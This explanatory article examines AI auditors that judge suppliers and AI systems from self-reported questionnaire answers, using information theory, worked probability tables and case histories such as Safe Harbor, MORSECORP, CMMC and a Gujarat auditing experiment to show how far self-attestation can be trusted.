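# AI Auditors That Rely on the Audited Party's Own Description of Itself

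## What an AI audit based on self-reported answers is

In an AI audit based on self-reported answers, a language model judges a company, a product or an AI system from what that party has stated about itself, usually in a completed questionnaire, sometimes with policies and other documents attached. The *AI auditor* is the language model or the software around it. The *audited party* is the company, product team or AI system under assessment. The *verdict* is the resulting score, risk level, or pass or fail.

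Audits based on self-reported answers predate AI. Companies that buy software and services have long sent security questionnaires to their suppliers, and many regulators let a company declare its own compliance. A *self-attestation* is a party's own statement that it meets a requirement, which the recipient accepts without an outside check. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) describe EU cybersecurity law as moving from periodic external audits toward continuous self-assessment, so that each regime ultimately depends on how truthfully organisations answer.

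Language models came into these audits because someone has to read all the answers. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, describes analysts working through hundreds of questionnaire responses that differ only slightly. In ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), a vendor-sponsored survey of 1,465 practitioners, 63% said a single supplier assessment takes more than 40 staff hours. More than half of the organisations in KPMG's *Achieving resilience in third-party risk management* (2026), a survey of 851 professionals, were exploring AI for this work, but only 15% of leaders had high confidence in the data underlying their programmes.

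### One audit from start to finish

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) simulated a medium-sized company that holds sensitive customer data and wants to hire a supplier. The supplier's staff will need access to the company's network, so the company wants to know how risky the deal is before signing. The researchers wrote both the company's questions and the supplier's answers, then gave them to five language models from 2025.

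The buyer first chooses questions that suit the supplier, typically from a large stock drawn from security standards, as Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*. An online HR platform gets questions about data privacy and cloud security, while a hardware repair firm gets questions about physical access. Pinto and colleagues used the CIS Controls, a list of 18 security practices from the Center for Internet Security, and wrote one question for each, such as whether the company has a detailed inventory of its software.

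The supplier then answers. To make the answers realistic, the researchers based them on a pattern in earlier assessments, where suppliers took a positive view of their own security, admitted some limitations, and wrote more than the question required. Their invented supplier reports that about 85% of its software is in the inventory, that it scans for vulnerabilities every month, and that it can restore critical data within eight hours. Each of these is a *claim*, meaning one checkable statement, and a single answer often contains several. The answer about activity logs contains at least four: automatic collection from all systems, encrypted storage, regular review by a dedicated team, and retention for 12 months.

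The researchers then asked each model to score the answers as the buyer's security analyst, told it what the supplier would have access to, and set a scale from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). Each model rated all 18 answers, justified each rating in writing, and then rated the supplier as a whole. The researchers repeated this five times per model in separate conversations and averaged the results.

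The simulation stops at the rating, but a real buyer has to act on it. Suppose the buyer signs at an overall rating of 4 or below, demands improvements between 4 and 7, and rejects the supplier above 7. If a supplier rated 3 gets the contract but doesn't meet the buyer's requirements, the verdict was a *false pass*. If a well-run supplier answered curtly, got an 8 and lost the contract, the verdict was a *false fail*. A supplier that loses a contract unfairly has good reason to complain, but nobody complains about a false pass, and the buyer may only learn of it after a breach.

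Nobody in this process looked at the supplier's systems. That would have required *independent evidence*, meaning information that bears on a claim but that the audited party did not choose or write. Such evidence includes the buyer's own scan or a court filing, but not a screenshot that the supplier picked out.

### Where such audits are in use

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public scheme of this kind. Cloud providers file self-assessments in its STAR registry, and since June 2025 a language model has graded these assessments by question and domain, and a provider that passes earns a badge (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). In *Valid-AI-ted*, the association's chief executive, Reavis (2025), expected procurement teams to filter suppliers by minimum score. The scheme now also covers AI services, and the association's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR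 for AI* advertises "automated validation without a third-party audit".

A provider that fails gets private feedback on each control and can try again, up to ten times for non-members and without limit for members. A higher score on the second attempt could mean that the provider fixed the control or only rewrote the answer, and the badge is the same either way. The registry does separate this tier from a higher one that requires an independent assessment. The two tiers are different *assurance levels*, which are stated degrees of confidence in an audit's conclusion, tied to the access and evidence behind it.

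Self-service checkers for the EU AI Act are a second use. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve of them. Ten rely mainly on what users enter about their own systems, but only two of those ten have AI-based functions. A third use is certification support. In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) built language-model agents that compare a company's documents with the requirements of IT-Grundschutz, a German government security standard.

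AI can also review vendors without relying on their answers. In United Nations University's *Vanguard-MAS*, agents search the web for a vendor's breaches, lawsuits and certifications, another agent looks for counter-arguments, and people review the outcome. The search will still return some of the vendor's own marketing, but it can also find records the vendor did not write, such as lawsuits.

### How much an answer can reveal

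When an AI auditor is given only the audited party's answers, its verdict cannot be more informative about the facts than those answers combined with what the model learned in training. The model may have learned, for example, how common a control is among firms of a certain size, or that a well-known supplier suffered a breach two years ago.

This follows from a theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality. Let X be the fact in question (does the supplier review its access rights or not?), A the answers, B the model's background knowledge and V the verdict. Given A and B, the only other thing that affects V is the randomness in how the model generates text, and that has no connection with X. It follows that

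I(X; V) ≤ I(X; A, B)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Better prompts and finer scoring scales can bring the left side closer to the right side but never above it. A newer model may come with more background knowledge, which raises the right side a little. For a small private supplier it won't help much, since no training data records whether last month's backup actually worked.

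An AI audit based on self-reported answers may be able to find much more than a tired analyst would in the same pages. In the simulated questionnaire, the supplier says about 85% of its software is in an inventory, then a few answers later claims vulnerability management for all assets, including applications. A company can't reliably manage flaws in software it has no record of. A model that compares every answer with every other can usefully flag this tension, but it can't determine from the same 18 answers which statement is wrong.

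Before their main experiment, Pinto and colleagues gave the models four sets of simplified answers: all yes, all no, mostly yes and mostly no. All five models rated them coherently, as a scorer should, but this means that a supplier that answers yes eighteen times gets the same rating whether or not any of those answers are true.

How strongly a supplier's yes indicates that it has a control depends on how many suppliers without the control would also say yes. The left column below shows the result for 1,000 suppliers if 70% have the control, 98% of those say so when asked, and 60% of the rest also say yes. The right column changes only the last figure, from 60% to 10%.

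| | 60% of those without it say yes | 10% of those without it say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Have the control and say yes | 686 | 686 |
| Lack the control and say yes | 180 | 30 |
| Total who say yes | 866 | 716 |
| Probability that a yes is true | 79% | 96% |

Before asking, the buyer could have assumed a 70% chance that the control was there. A yes raises that to only 79% in the left column, but to 96% in the right column.

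The reason is easier to see in odds, which start at 7 to 3. A yes multiplies them by the rate of yes answers among suppliers with the control, divided by the rate among suppliers without it. That ratio is 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, in the left column and 0.98/0.10, or 9.8, in the right. Almost all the room for improvement is in the denominator, because even if every supplier with the control said yes, the 79% would only rise to 80%.

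A no is far more informative than a yes. In the left column, 134 suppliers say no and only 14 of them have the control, so a no cuts the probability that a supplier has it from 70% to about 10%. Under these assumptions, a questionnaire is a decent way to find gaps that suppliers admit to, but a poor way to confirm that a supplier has no gaps.

Asking a second question about the same control would raise the 79% to 86% if the errors in the two answers were independent. They rarely are, because the same person with the same incentives answers both. If every supplier that wrongly says yes to the first question also wrongly says yes to the second, the second answer adds nothing.

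The design of some software makes this problem worse. Kekatos and colleagues, who work on two EU-funded compliance platforms for small businesses, inspected the platforms' code. When a user answers one question, the platform copies the answer and the attached evidence to every linked question, including questions from other legal frameworks. They estimate the number of resulting claims as 1 + k(F − 1), where F is the number of frameworks and k is the average number of cross-framework links per question. With four frameworks and k = 3, one human answer becomes ten claims. In their worked example, a user attaches a vulnerability scan that covered only one of a product's three components, and the mistake carries over to four claims under three frameworks. Because they analyzed software design, their work doesn't establish how often users make such mistakes. An AI auditor that scores ten claims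 produced by one answer will find them consistent with one another, but they contain no more information than that answer.

An auditor can reduce the share of suppliers that say yes without having the control, either by asking questions that are harder to answer wrongly or by making a wrong answer risky. A *spot check*, in which the auditor verifies a randomly chosen claim against independent evidence, can make a wrong answer risky if suppliers know about it in advance. Alternatively, the auditor can replace the supplier's answer with better evidence.

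Financial auditing standards have long limited how far auditors can rely on the audited party's own statements. Under AUASB's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2018), the Australian counterpart of an international auditing standard, written statements from management "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own". The auditor must still obtain them, partly because the auditor cannot conclude that management has handed over all the relevant information unless management confirms it. If a statement conflicts with other evidence and the auditor cannot resolve the conflict, the auditor must reconsider how far to trust management. Self-attestation therefore has a place in a serious audit, as a statement that a named person is accountable for and that other evidence can contradict.

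### False answers, slanted answers and misreadings

Suppose a buyer asks whether a supplier reviews its users' access rights periodically. The AI auditor can reach a wrong verdict because the supplier's answer is false, because the answer is true but slanted, or because the model misreads a fair answer. These three causes need different remedies, although people often describe them all as "the AI got it wrong".

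The supplier might write "yes, every quarter" when the last review took place two years ago. This needn't be a lie. According to Kekatos and colleagues, self-assessments tend to be favourable because people like to look good, the least knowledgeable respondents are also the least aware of their gaps, and a favourable answer saves work. Increasingly, an AI assistant drafts the answer and a busy employee accepts it. If the answer is consistent with the rest of the questionnaire, only outside evidence will show that it is wrong.

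The supplier might instead write that it has a documented, board-approved access control policy that limits each employee to the access they need. All of this could be true without answering the question. Nour Eldin and colleagues use almost the same pair, a documented policy and a periodic review of access rights, to show that two questions on one topic can test different things. A reader who concludes that the reviews happen has been misled by *framing*, the wording, order and emphasis a party chooses when presenting the same facts. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that assess compliance with AI regulation, warns that developers could "game" such models through their technical documentation. Even without knowing the truth about any supplier, an auditor can measure its own susceptibility to framing by rewording the answers, keeping the facts the same, and calculating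 the share of verdicts that change, called the *flip rate*.

Finally, the supplier might write that it reviews employees' access twice a year but has not yet started reviewing contractors' access. That answer is fair, so if the model records full compliance, or none, the auditor is at fault. A careful person could correct the error by rereading the answer. Muth and Margraf could isolate errors of this kind because they used a fictional company for which experts had already written the correct results. Their agents were worse at judging whether requirements had been met than at extracting information.

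A stronger model should misread fewer answers, and it may get better at noticing when a polished paragraph about policy doesn't answer the question about reviews. But it still can't detect a false answer that is consistent with the supplier's other answers. The usual way to validate an AI auditor, comparing its ratings with those of human experts, doesn't detect such answers either. Pinto and colleagues had 50 people with security and IT backgrounds rate the same 18 answers that the five models had rated. Such a comparison can show where a model reads an answer differently from a professional, but all 55 raters had only the supplier's answers to judge from.

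## How truthful self-reported answers have been in earlier schemes

The example of 1,000 suppliers assumed that 60% of those without a control still claimed to have it. Measuring the real figure requires comparing answers with facts, which few schemes have done for a fair sample. Most of the evidence comes from partial checks, including a consultancy's review of a privacy register, a broker's claims files, government audits of defence contractors and a handful of lawsuits. Only one of the checks below was a randomised experiment. False answers were common where nobody was checking, but answers that are unreliable individually can still be informative in aggregate.

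### Supplier questionnaires

Many buyers send suppliers one of two standard forms. The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) comes from Shared Assessments, a membership group for people who manage supplier risk. The Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, and cloud providers file it in the STAR registry. Version 4 of the CAIQ has 261 questions, and providers answer each with yes, no or not applicable, plus comments. The supplier's security or sales staff fill in the form, and usually only an analyst at the buyer checks it, who has nothing else to compare it with.

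Supplier security questionnaires are the oldest and most common scheme, but there is little public evidence of how truthful the answers are. A buyer who discovers a false answer has little reason to publish it, and a confidentiality clause often forbids it. Surveys have measured trust in the answers, not how often they are false. In *State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2020), the security-ratings company RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute reported that 84% of the risk professionals they surveyed used questionnaires, but only 14% were highly confident that the answers reflected suppliers' actual security. RiskRecon sells an alternative to questionnaires, so it has an interest in this finding. Measured rates of false answers are available only for other schemes.

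### Safe Harbor

From 2000 to 2015, American companies could receive personal data from the EU by joining the Safe Harbor programme. Each year, a company certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles, and Commerce added the company to a public list without auditing it. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a false promise as a deceptive practice, but it brought no such case in the first eight years.

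In 2008 Chris Connolly of the consultancy Galexia checked the Safe Harbor membership list for *The US Safe Harbor: Fact or Fiction?* Of its 1,597 entries, 1,109 remained after Connolly removed duplicates, defunct companies and lapsed certifications. Only 348 of those (31%) met the enforcement principle, which required members to offer individuals an independent and affordable way to complain. Connolly also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

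So more than two-thirds of current members failed a requirement that anyone with a web browser could check. Some failed merely because they had named an expensive arbitrator or none at all, which did not mean that they mishandled data. But Connolly did not examine data handling, so the share of members that met all seven principles could have been even lower than the share that met this requirement.

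The Federal Trade Commission began bringing Safe Harbor cases in 2009. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck Safe Harbor down, mainly because of American surveillance law, but the judges added that a self-certification system depends on effective means of detecting and supervising violations. Its current successor, the 2023 Data Privacy Framework, still relies on self-certification, though the Commerce Department does more checking. An AI auditor could probably repeat most of Connolly's review in an afternoon if it could read the companies' websites as well as their certifications.

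### Cyber-insurance applications

A company that applies for cyber insurance describes its own security on the application form. The insurer may scan the company's internet-facing systems, but it often examines the internal ones only after a claim.

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers that it required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for administrators' access to its systems. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers investigated and concluded that the company had used it only for its firewall. Travelers sued in July 2022 to have the policy declared void from the start. The following month they agreed to cancel it, and no court decided whether anyone had lied. Because the company did use multi-factor authentication for its firewall, a hurried employee could have given that answer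 in good faith.

The best evidence in favour of questionnaires also comes from insurance. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan matched hundreds of clients' self-assessments with its records of cyber claims. Companies that reported hardening their systems (switching off unneeded functions and tightening default settings) were less than a fifth as likely to have had an incident as companies that did not. Companies that reported patching serious vulnerabilities were about half as likely to have had an incident. These patterns would not have appeared if clients had answered at random.

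Multi-factor authentication showed a much weaker association, a factor of 1.4. Marsh McLennan said this was because it works only when a company applies it to all remote access, all administrator accounts and all sensitive data. International Control Services would have answered yes on the form without meeting that standard.

The association between answers and claims is compatible with a great deal of false answering, as the earlier example shows. Of the 1,000 suppliers, 866 said yes and 180 of those were wrong. Suppose that a company with the control has a 2% chance of an incident in a year and a company without it has a 10% chance. Then:

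- Among the 866 that said yes, the expected number of incidents is 686 × 0.02 + 180 × 0.10 = 31.7, a rate of 3.7%.
- Among the 134 that said no, it is 14 × 0.02 + 120 × 0.10 = 12.3, a rate of 9.2%.

The answers predict a 2.5-fold difference in incidents even though 60% of the companies without the control gave a false answer. The true difference is fivefold, so the false answers halved the measured effect. An insurer can still make money on a 2.5-fold difference because it averages out wrong answers over thousands of policies, but a hospital deciding whether one supplier may hold its patient records can't do that.

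Insurance applicants also have a reason to answer carefully that many suppliers lack, because a false answer can void the policy when they need it. Marsh McLennan's results may therefore make questionnaires in general seem more reliable than they are. The results also can't show that an individual answer was true, because most companies with bad security get through any given year without a claim.

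### Self-scored security at US defence contractors

The fullest public record of any such scheme comes from the US Defense Department. Its contractors that keep sensitive but unclassified material, such as drawings and test data, on their own systems must meet the 110 security requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

For years, the Department of Defense (DoD) mostly relied on contractors' own representations, submitted with their bids, that they had implemented its cybersecurity requirements. It verified implementation only "in some instances", according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) checked such representations, beginning with 26 of 12,075 contractors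 that had contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen were unsuitable, for instance because their contracts had expired. The auditors assessed the other nine and found deficiencies at all of them, in areas such as multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and fixing known vulnerabilities.

The auditors found deficiencies at all nine contractors, but they did not draw a statistical sample, so the result can't be projected onto the other 12,000. A deficiency also did not necessarily mean that a contractor had made a false statement, because the rules allowed gaps as long as the contractor wrote down a plan for closing them. More generally, the auditors found that the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance before awarding a contract and did not always know which contractors held sensitive material.

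From November 2020, contractors had to submit a score calculated by the department's method. A contractor starts at 110 and subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how serious the gap is, down to a minimum of −203. For the basic assessment, the contractor calculates the score itself and enters it in a government database. The department reserved the right to send its own assessors, with full access to facilities, systems and staff.

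Contractors were still reporting on themselves, although a number looks more rigorous than a promise. In a 2022 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General again found contractors with basic security gaps, including five that did not restrict the use of removable media and four that left inactive accounts open. It again attributed the gaps to contracting officers not verifying compliance.

#### MORSECORP

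MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company in July 2022 that its actual score was −142. The company left the 104 in the database until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's warning and three months after the government subpoenaed it. MORSECORP admitted these facts in the settlement, which the department announced in March 2025. It also admitted that it had not fully implemented the required controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023.

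Foley & Lardner (2025), a law firm, notes that the consultant had found 78% of the required measures missing, which is about 86 of the 110. Each unmet requirement lowers the score by at least one point from a maximum of 110, so a score of 104 allows at most six. If the company's security was much the same in January 2021 as in July 2022, it counted at least 80 of the 86 missing requirements as met, a false-yes rate of at least 93%.

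The 93% figure comes from one company that the government chose to pursue, so it is not an estimate for contractors in general. It does show how wrong a single respondent can be across a whole questionnaire. Because the false answers were not isolated slips, a second, related question might not have exposed them. According to Foley & Lardner, the settlement does not indicate any breach. An analysis based on insurance claims would therefore have counted MORSECORP as a company with good answers and no losses.

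A whistleblower brought the lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for government money and keep part of what the government recovers. The whistleblower's share was $851,000. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first to rest on a contractor's failure to promptly correct its self-assessed score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

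That basis for liability can put contractors that seek outside review at a disadvantage. The best evidence against MORSECORP was a consultant's report, which the company had only because it let somebody look. A contractor that never hires a consultant has no such document. The False Claims Act also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but those are harder to prove than actual knowledge when a consultant has reported a score of −142 to the company.

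#### Georgia Tech

In December 2020, Georgia Tech and its contracting arm, Georgia Tech Research Corporation, submitted a score of 98 for the whole campus. The Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* describes the government's allegations that the university had no campus-wide IT system and that the score was for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that would never handle protected defence information. The government also alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research for the military had no security plan until at least February 2020 and ran no anti-virus software until December 2021.

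Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team filed the suit in July 2022. According to the settlement agreement published by the Department of Justice, the government joined the suit in February 2024. The case ended in September 2025 without a finding of liability. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025) reported that the university had denied the allegations from the outset and said they mischaracterised its commitment to cybersecurity.

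If the allegations were right, all 110 answers behind the score of 98 could have been accurate for the environment they described. A language model that compared the answers would have found nothing wrong. The missing information was which computers the answers described and whether the research took place on them.

#### How rare enforcement has been

The Justice Department's settlement with MORSECORP was its ninth since it announced an initiative against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and the third that focused on knowing non-compliance with NIST SP 800-171, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The two largest settlements were about $11 million each. By October 2024, government assessors had examined 357 organisations, including the major prime contractors. The Department of Defense estimated that 8,350 medium and large entities would eventually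 need outside certification against the same standard. Even if all 357 were among them, more than 95% of those entities had never had a government assessment.

### Third-party certification and its suspension

The US Department of Defense announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, in 2019 as a way "to move away from a 'self-attestation' model". Seven years later, self-assessment is still the main requirement in force.

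CMMC has three levels. Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements and calls for a yearly self-assessment. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. Every three years, the contractor either assesses itself or hires an accredited private assessor, depending on the contract. Level 3 adds 24 requirements and a government assessment. At every level the contractor must also affirm its compliance each year, which gives the government a dated statement to hold it to. A Level 2 contractor that meets at least 80% of the requirements can pass conditionally if the rules allow the remaining ones to wait, but it must meet them within 180 days.

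The department issued an interim rule in 2020 and redesigned the programme in 2021 after an internal review. It finalised the programme's rules in October 2024 and its contract clauses in September 2025. The law-firm analysis *Additional Analysis on DOD's Final Rule* (2025) gives 10 November 2025 as the start of a three-year phase-in.

| Phase | Planned start | Main addition | Position in autumn 2026 |
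|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Private assessors at Level 2 | Suspended on 13 July 2026 |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | On hold |
| 4 | November 2028 | All applicable contracts | On hold |

The suspension came four months before outside assessment would have become routine. The Department of War's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), keeps all the self-assessment requirements and promises "select government-led assessments" in the meantime. A companion memo went further, telling contracting officers to remove private and government certification requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

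The department's stated reasons were cost and capacity. The Small Business Administration had estimated that third-party certification could cost a small firm about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, as reported in the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). The shortage was foreseeable, because in 2024 the department had expected private assessors to complete 135 assessments in the first year and 673 in the second, together less than a tenth of the 8,350 entities.

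Neither reason bears on whether self-assessed scores are true. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and that Davies conceded this is "something that we need to resolve". Davies also argued that a certificate records one moment while security changes constantly. That is a fair criticism of assessments done every three years, but it applies equally to self-assessments done at the same interval.

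The department received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, when it asked industry for comments. Davies said that people, not AI, were reading all of them. In late October, the task force in charge of the review outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

#### Contractors' own doubts

A survey from the months before the suspension suggests that contractors themselves have doubts about the scores. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors, commissioned the poll of 302 of them in May 2026, and *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports the results. The average self-assessed score rose in a year from 33 to 51, a five-year high, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their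 score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%.

The suspension came two months after the poll, so it can't explain the drop. One plausible explanation is that contractors preparing for outside assessors learned how much evidence an assessor would want and reviewed their old answers. If so, the prospect of a check made respondents more critical of their answers, though apparently not enough to lower the scores.

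The average of 51 is far below the perfect score of 110, so many contractors are admitting serious gaps to a customer they want to keep. A low self-score is believable for the same reason that a "no" on a questionnaire is, but high scores need checking.

In a survey that MeriTalk reported in 2026, 63% of contractors that had gone through an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. This gives a rough idea of how many self-assessed contractors would fail one. Nearly all of those surveyed had used an outside firm to prepare, and most of those assessed so early had presumably expected to pass. Contractors that stayed with self-assessment might well do worse, but the figures can't establish that and are themselves self-reported.

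### The software-security attestation form

The US government also relied on self-attestation from software producers, and there is even less of a record of how truthful their answers were. A 2022 Office of Management and Budget policy allowed federal agencies to use a company's software only if the company attested that it followed certain secure development practices, such as separating the systems it builds software on from the rest of its network. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the standard form in March 2024. The chief executive or an authorised delegate signed it, or the company could instead submit an assessment by an accredited outside assessor.

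In January 2025 President Biden ordered the agency to check a sample of the attestations against supporting documents and the government to publish the results. Those checks would have shown how often the attestations were accurate, a figure that is missing for supplier questionnaires. President Trump removed the provisions in June 2025, before they produced any results. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the 2022 policy, calling the process burdensome. Agencies may still ask for the form, but no government-wide rule requires it.

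### When a false answer pays

Suppose a supplier would gain $2 million from a contract that it can win only by claiming a control it doesn't have. If it has a 2% chance of being caught and would then pay $20 million, the expected penalty is 0.02 × $20 million = $0.4 million. The false answer therefore has an expected financial gain of $1.6 million.

In general, a false answer pays when

G > p × L

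where G is the gain, p the chance of detection and L the loss if detected. In this example the balance tips at a detection chance of 10%. The buyer could also leave detection at 2% and raise the penalty to $100 million, but that works only on suppliers that have $100 million. A small company can lose no more than everything it owns, so beyond a certain point bigger penalties stop deterring it, while more checking still does.

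A defence contractor with a 2% chance of having to pay the $4.6 million that MORSECORP paid faces an expected cost of $92,000. The contractors in CyberSheath's survey spend an average of $155,204 a year on complying with the defence rules. A contractor could therefore save money on average by skipping that work and reporting a good score anyway, even before counting the contracts that the score helps it win. But the true chance of detection is unknown, and the comparison leaves out legal fees, lost reputation and exclusion from future contracts, each of which could make misreporting more expensive than complying.

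Many people would not lie at any of these odds, but the same calculation also determines how much effort a company puts into avoiding honest mistakes. If a wrong yes carries little penalty and a careful answer takes two days of an engineer's time, the company will tend to answer quickly, and quick answers tend to be yes. The person filling in the form may also have different incentives from the company. A salesperson can earn a commission on the contract this quarter and leave before anyone discovers the problem.

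Whistleblowers raise the chance of detecting a false answer more cheaply than inspectors do, because they already know the facts. The two Georgia Tech whistleblowers shared $201,250, or 23% of the settlement, and the MORSECORP whistleblower received 18.5% of that company's settlement. Most software buyers can't offer similar rewards. Whistleblowing may also become less common as AI assistants draft more of the answers, because employees won't know that an answer is false if none of them has compared it with the facts.

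### Auditors paid by the companies they inspect

CMMC's suspended second phase would have required contractors to choose and pay a private assessor from a marketplace instead of assessing themselves. An experiment in India suggests that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can work almost as badly as having no audit.

In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. They left roughly half under the existing system. For the other 233 they changed several things at once:

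- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random selection of the measurements, usually within days.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

The researchers also commissioned independent measurements at factories under the existing system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Even if every factory they reported as over the limit really was, the auditors had passed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%.

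Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a violating reading as compliant. The factories then cut their emissions, apparently because bad readings now reached the regulator. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement cannot be due only to the trial recruiting more honest people.

Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the main comparison can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements. Emissions are also easier to measure twice than most security controls. Still, if a buyer could cut the false-yes rate in the supplier example by the same 80%, from 60% to 12%, the probability that a yes is true would rise from 79% to 95%.

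The company that sells an AI auditor has fees to protect, even though the model itself does not. If its paying customers are the audited parties, it is in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors under the old system, because it could lose business by choosing a stricter model or a higher pass mark. Strange Loop Canon's essay *Who Audits the Auditors?* adds that a model also depends on its context, including which facts reach it, who summarised them and what counts as success. An audited party that controls these can influence the verdict without paying anyone.

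### Choosing a starting estimate

These results are hard to combine because they measure different things. Connolly's 69% is the share of yes answers that were wrong. The 88% from Gujarat is the share of violators that passed, which corresponds to the 60% in the supplier example, although in Gujarat professional auditors gave the passes. The inspector general's nine out of nine is the share of companies with at least one deficiency, and a mostly honest company can still have one among 110 requirements.

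A buyer therefore can't look up a single false-answer rate, but can work with a range. The table shows the probability that a "yes" is true for different starting points, still assuming that 98% of suppliers with a control say they have it.

| Share of suppliers that have the control | 10% of those without it say yes | 60% say yes | 90% say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 41% | 32% |
| 70% | 96% | 79% | 72% |
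| 90% | 99% | 94% | 91% |

A yes moves the estimate by only one or two points in the right-hand column, which is close to what happened in Gujarat. A buyer might use that column when the contract is valuable, the control is expensive and nobody will check. The left-hand column suits questions about controls that cost little and are easy to check, such as whether the supplier publishes a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities. The middle column is a reasonable default when the buyer knows little about the supplier.

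The reliability of a yes depends as much on how many suppliers have the control as on how honest they are. Almost every company has some anti-virus software, so a yes to that question is probably true whoever gives it. Far fewer apply multi-factor authentication to every administrator account, and with 30% of suppliers doing so and 60% of the rest falsely claiming to, a yes is more likely to be false than true.

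MORSECORP's score is a reason not to apply these percentages to each answer separately. If false answers were spread evenly across suppliers, a company with 110 yes answers would almost certainly have some false ones, but almost never as many as 80. Some respondents are careful with every answer while others are careless or dishonest throughout, so finding one false answer should lower the auditor's confidence in all the supplier's other answers, including those on unrelated subjects.

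## Writing the questions and collecting the answers

In the example of 1,000 suppliers, 60% of those without a control claimed to have it. That share depends partly on how the auditor writes the questions and collects the answers.

### Six choices in designing a questionnaire

Yes/no answers are quick to give and easy to compare, and they leave no room for flattering prose. But they can't show that something is only partly true. A supplier that reviews employees' access rights but not contractors' has no accurate answer to "Do you review access rights?" and will probably choose yes. Free text lets the supplier explain the gap, but it also leaves room for slanted answers and misreadings. A fixed answer with a sentence or two of explanation is a reasonable compromise.

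The auditor also has to decide how specific to make each question. A general question suits every supplier and, if answered in free text, can bring out problems that the auditor hadn't thought of. It is nearly useless as a yes/no question, because almost every company does enough to answer yes. A specific question commits the supplier to a statement that someone could later disprove, but it covers only what the auditor thought to ask and can give away the desired answer. A supplier asked "Do you install critical patches within 14 days?" knows to say yes, while one asked "How many days did you take to install critical patches?" has to guess what the buyer would accept.

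Engineers usually know best whether a control works, but they don't always get the form. Loopio's *RFP Response Trends & Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 1,533 people who work on bids, found that 43% of proposal teams report to sales. Sales staff know how to answer a buyer, but they also want to win the contract. Executives can commit the company but may not know what happens day to day. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises so do the risks* describes a SANS Institute survey in which half of security leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. Just 57 senior executives took part, and they didn't necessarily work for the same organisations as the practitioners, so the gap is only suggestive. A buyer can ask for the engineer responsible for each control to answer the questions about it, and for an executive to sign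 the whole form.

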